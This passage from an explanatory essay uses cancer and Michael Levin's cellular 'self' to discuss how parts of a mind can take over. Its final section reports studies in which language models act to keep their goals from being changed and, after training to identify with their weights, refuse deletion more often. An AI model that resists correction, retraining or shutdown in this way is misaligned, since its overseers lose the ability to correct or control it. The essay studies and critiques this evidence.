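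Her examples are compatible with his expectation. Darwin's single theory explains both why bats have sonar and why hawks have sharp eyes. A single elegant theory of minds might likewise allow several stable forms of mind, and the open question would then be which conditions favour each.

### What stops a part from taking over?

Every kind of mind needs some protection against what Salamon calls "mind cancers", in which new goals take over part of it. She doubts that even a powerful AI, able to rewrite itself at will, could rule them out. Minds think because they can't foresee what they will find, so it may be impossible, or take too much effort, to guarantee that no discovery will disrupt their goals. For example, a man might study a political movement to refute it and end up joining. More speculatively, Salamon suggests that alien minds may be encoded in mathematics, "waiting to boot up"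 inside an AI as it reasons.

The problem gets worse as a paperclip maximiser runs more copies of itself. Suppose it runs a million copies in its factories, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of acquiring a different goal. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy acquires a different goal within the year is about 63 per cent.

Animals face a similar problem, since their bodies can contain trillions of cells that can each reproduce. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Tufts University biologist Michael Levin proposes how these cells work together. He defines a self by the scale of the goals it can pursue. A single cell can regulate only its own small region. When cells connect through *gap junctions*, tiny channels that carry electrical and chemical signals between neighbours, they can pursue larger goals that none of them could represent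 alone, such as building a limb of the right size. On Levin's account, a cell can become cancerous when it loses this connection. It is no more selfish than before, but its self shrinks to the size of one cell, so it treats the rest of the body as an environment to live off.

Brook Chernet and Levin tested part of this account in frog embryos in 2013. They gave the embryos cancer-causing genes, and some developed tumour-like growths. Cells in these growths had an abnormal voltage across their membranes, which could be detected before the growths were visible. When the researchers also added genes for ion channels that moved the voltage back towards normal, significantly fewer embryos developed growths, although the cancer-causing genes were still active.

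This is good evidence that a cell's electrical state affects whether it forms a tumour. Chernet and Levin traced the effect to a chemical pathway in which voltage influences how much of a small molecule enters the cell, and this affects which genes are active. The finding is weaker evidence for the idea of a shrinking self, because a biologist could accept this explanation without referring to selves.

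If something like Levin's account holds for minds, a part limits itself because it keeps receiving signals from the others. The part of Marta that loves canals will tend to stop work at midnight, without any rule or bribe, if it also registers her tiredness and her neighbour's disappointment. If it stopped registering them, it could take over her evenings without any ambition to rule her. By contrast, the auctions and vetoes that other researchers propose assume separate parts and try to manage the conflict between them.

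Connection can't be the whole answer, though. The parts that exploited bugs in Baum's program were fully connected to the others, and used the connection to get paid for nothing. Bodies have other safeguards besides connection. Immune cells kill some abnormal cells, and many damaged cells destroy themselves. Elephants have far more cells than people but don't seem to get more cancer. They carry about 20 copies of a gene that helps trigger this self-destruction, while people have one. Animals use resources to stay unified, as Salamon suspects minds do, and they still sometimes get cancer.

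### Language models

Language models sometimes act to prevent changes to their goals. Salamon asks whether they are converging on what any smart mind would do or imitating human predictions and fears about AI. Byrnes suggests that companies train their models to be helpful and honest and, implicitly, to want to remain so, which gives the models a reason to resist change. There is some evidence for convergence in *Utility Engineering*, for which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. More capable models had more consistent preferences, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). But *Alignment Revisited* (2025) found that even minor changes of context could substantially alter the preferences models expressed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury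 and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 59 per cent with it, while a smaller model in the same family passed 74 per cent with reasoning. The test is harsh, because one small dip counts as a failure, but the results give little support to the idea that coherence simply grows with size.

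Consistent choices may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out what seven models preferred, then told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer favoured the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to try hard, the judges favoured the results 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of better work. A utility function that fits a model's answers may therefore describe how it answers questions rather than what it pursues. However, the experiment covered only writing tasks, and a preference might still matter when a model chooses between actions.

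Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that a model's description of itself can change what it protects. They trained five models on short statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the running process or its goal. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete them 45 percentage points more often than they had before this training, yet most accepted deletion if an identical copy would carry on elsewhere. That counts against the view that models protect one fixed thing simply because they are intelligent, and it fits Salamon's suggestion that minds grow into the descriptions they adopt. But the statements specified when the model would "end", and the models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing in which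 people try to stay alive. All the tests were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They also didn't train any model on stories about AI, which would test more directly whether the stories are to blame.
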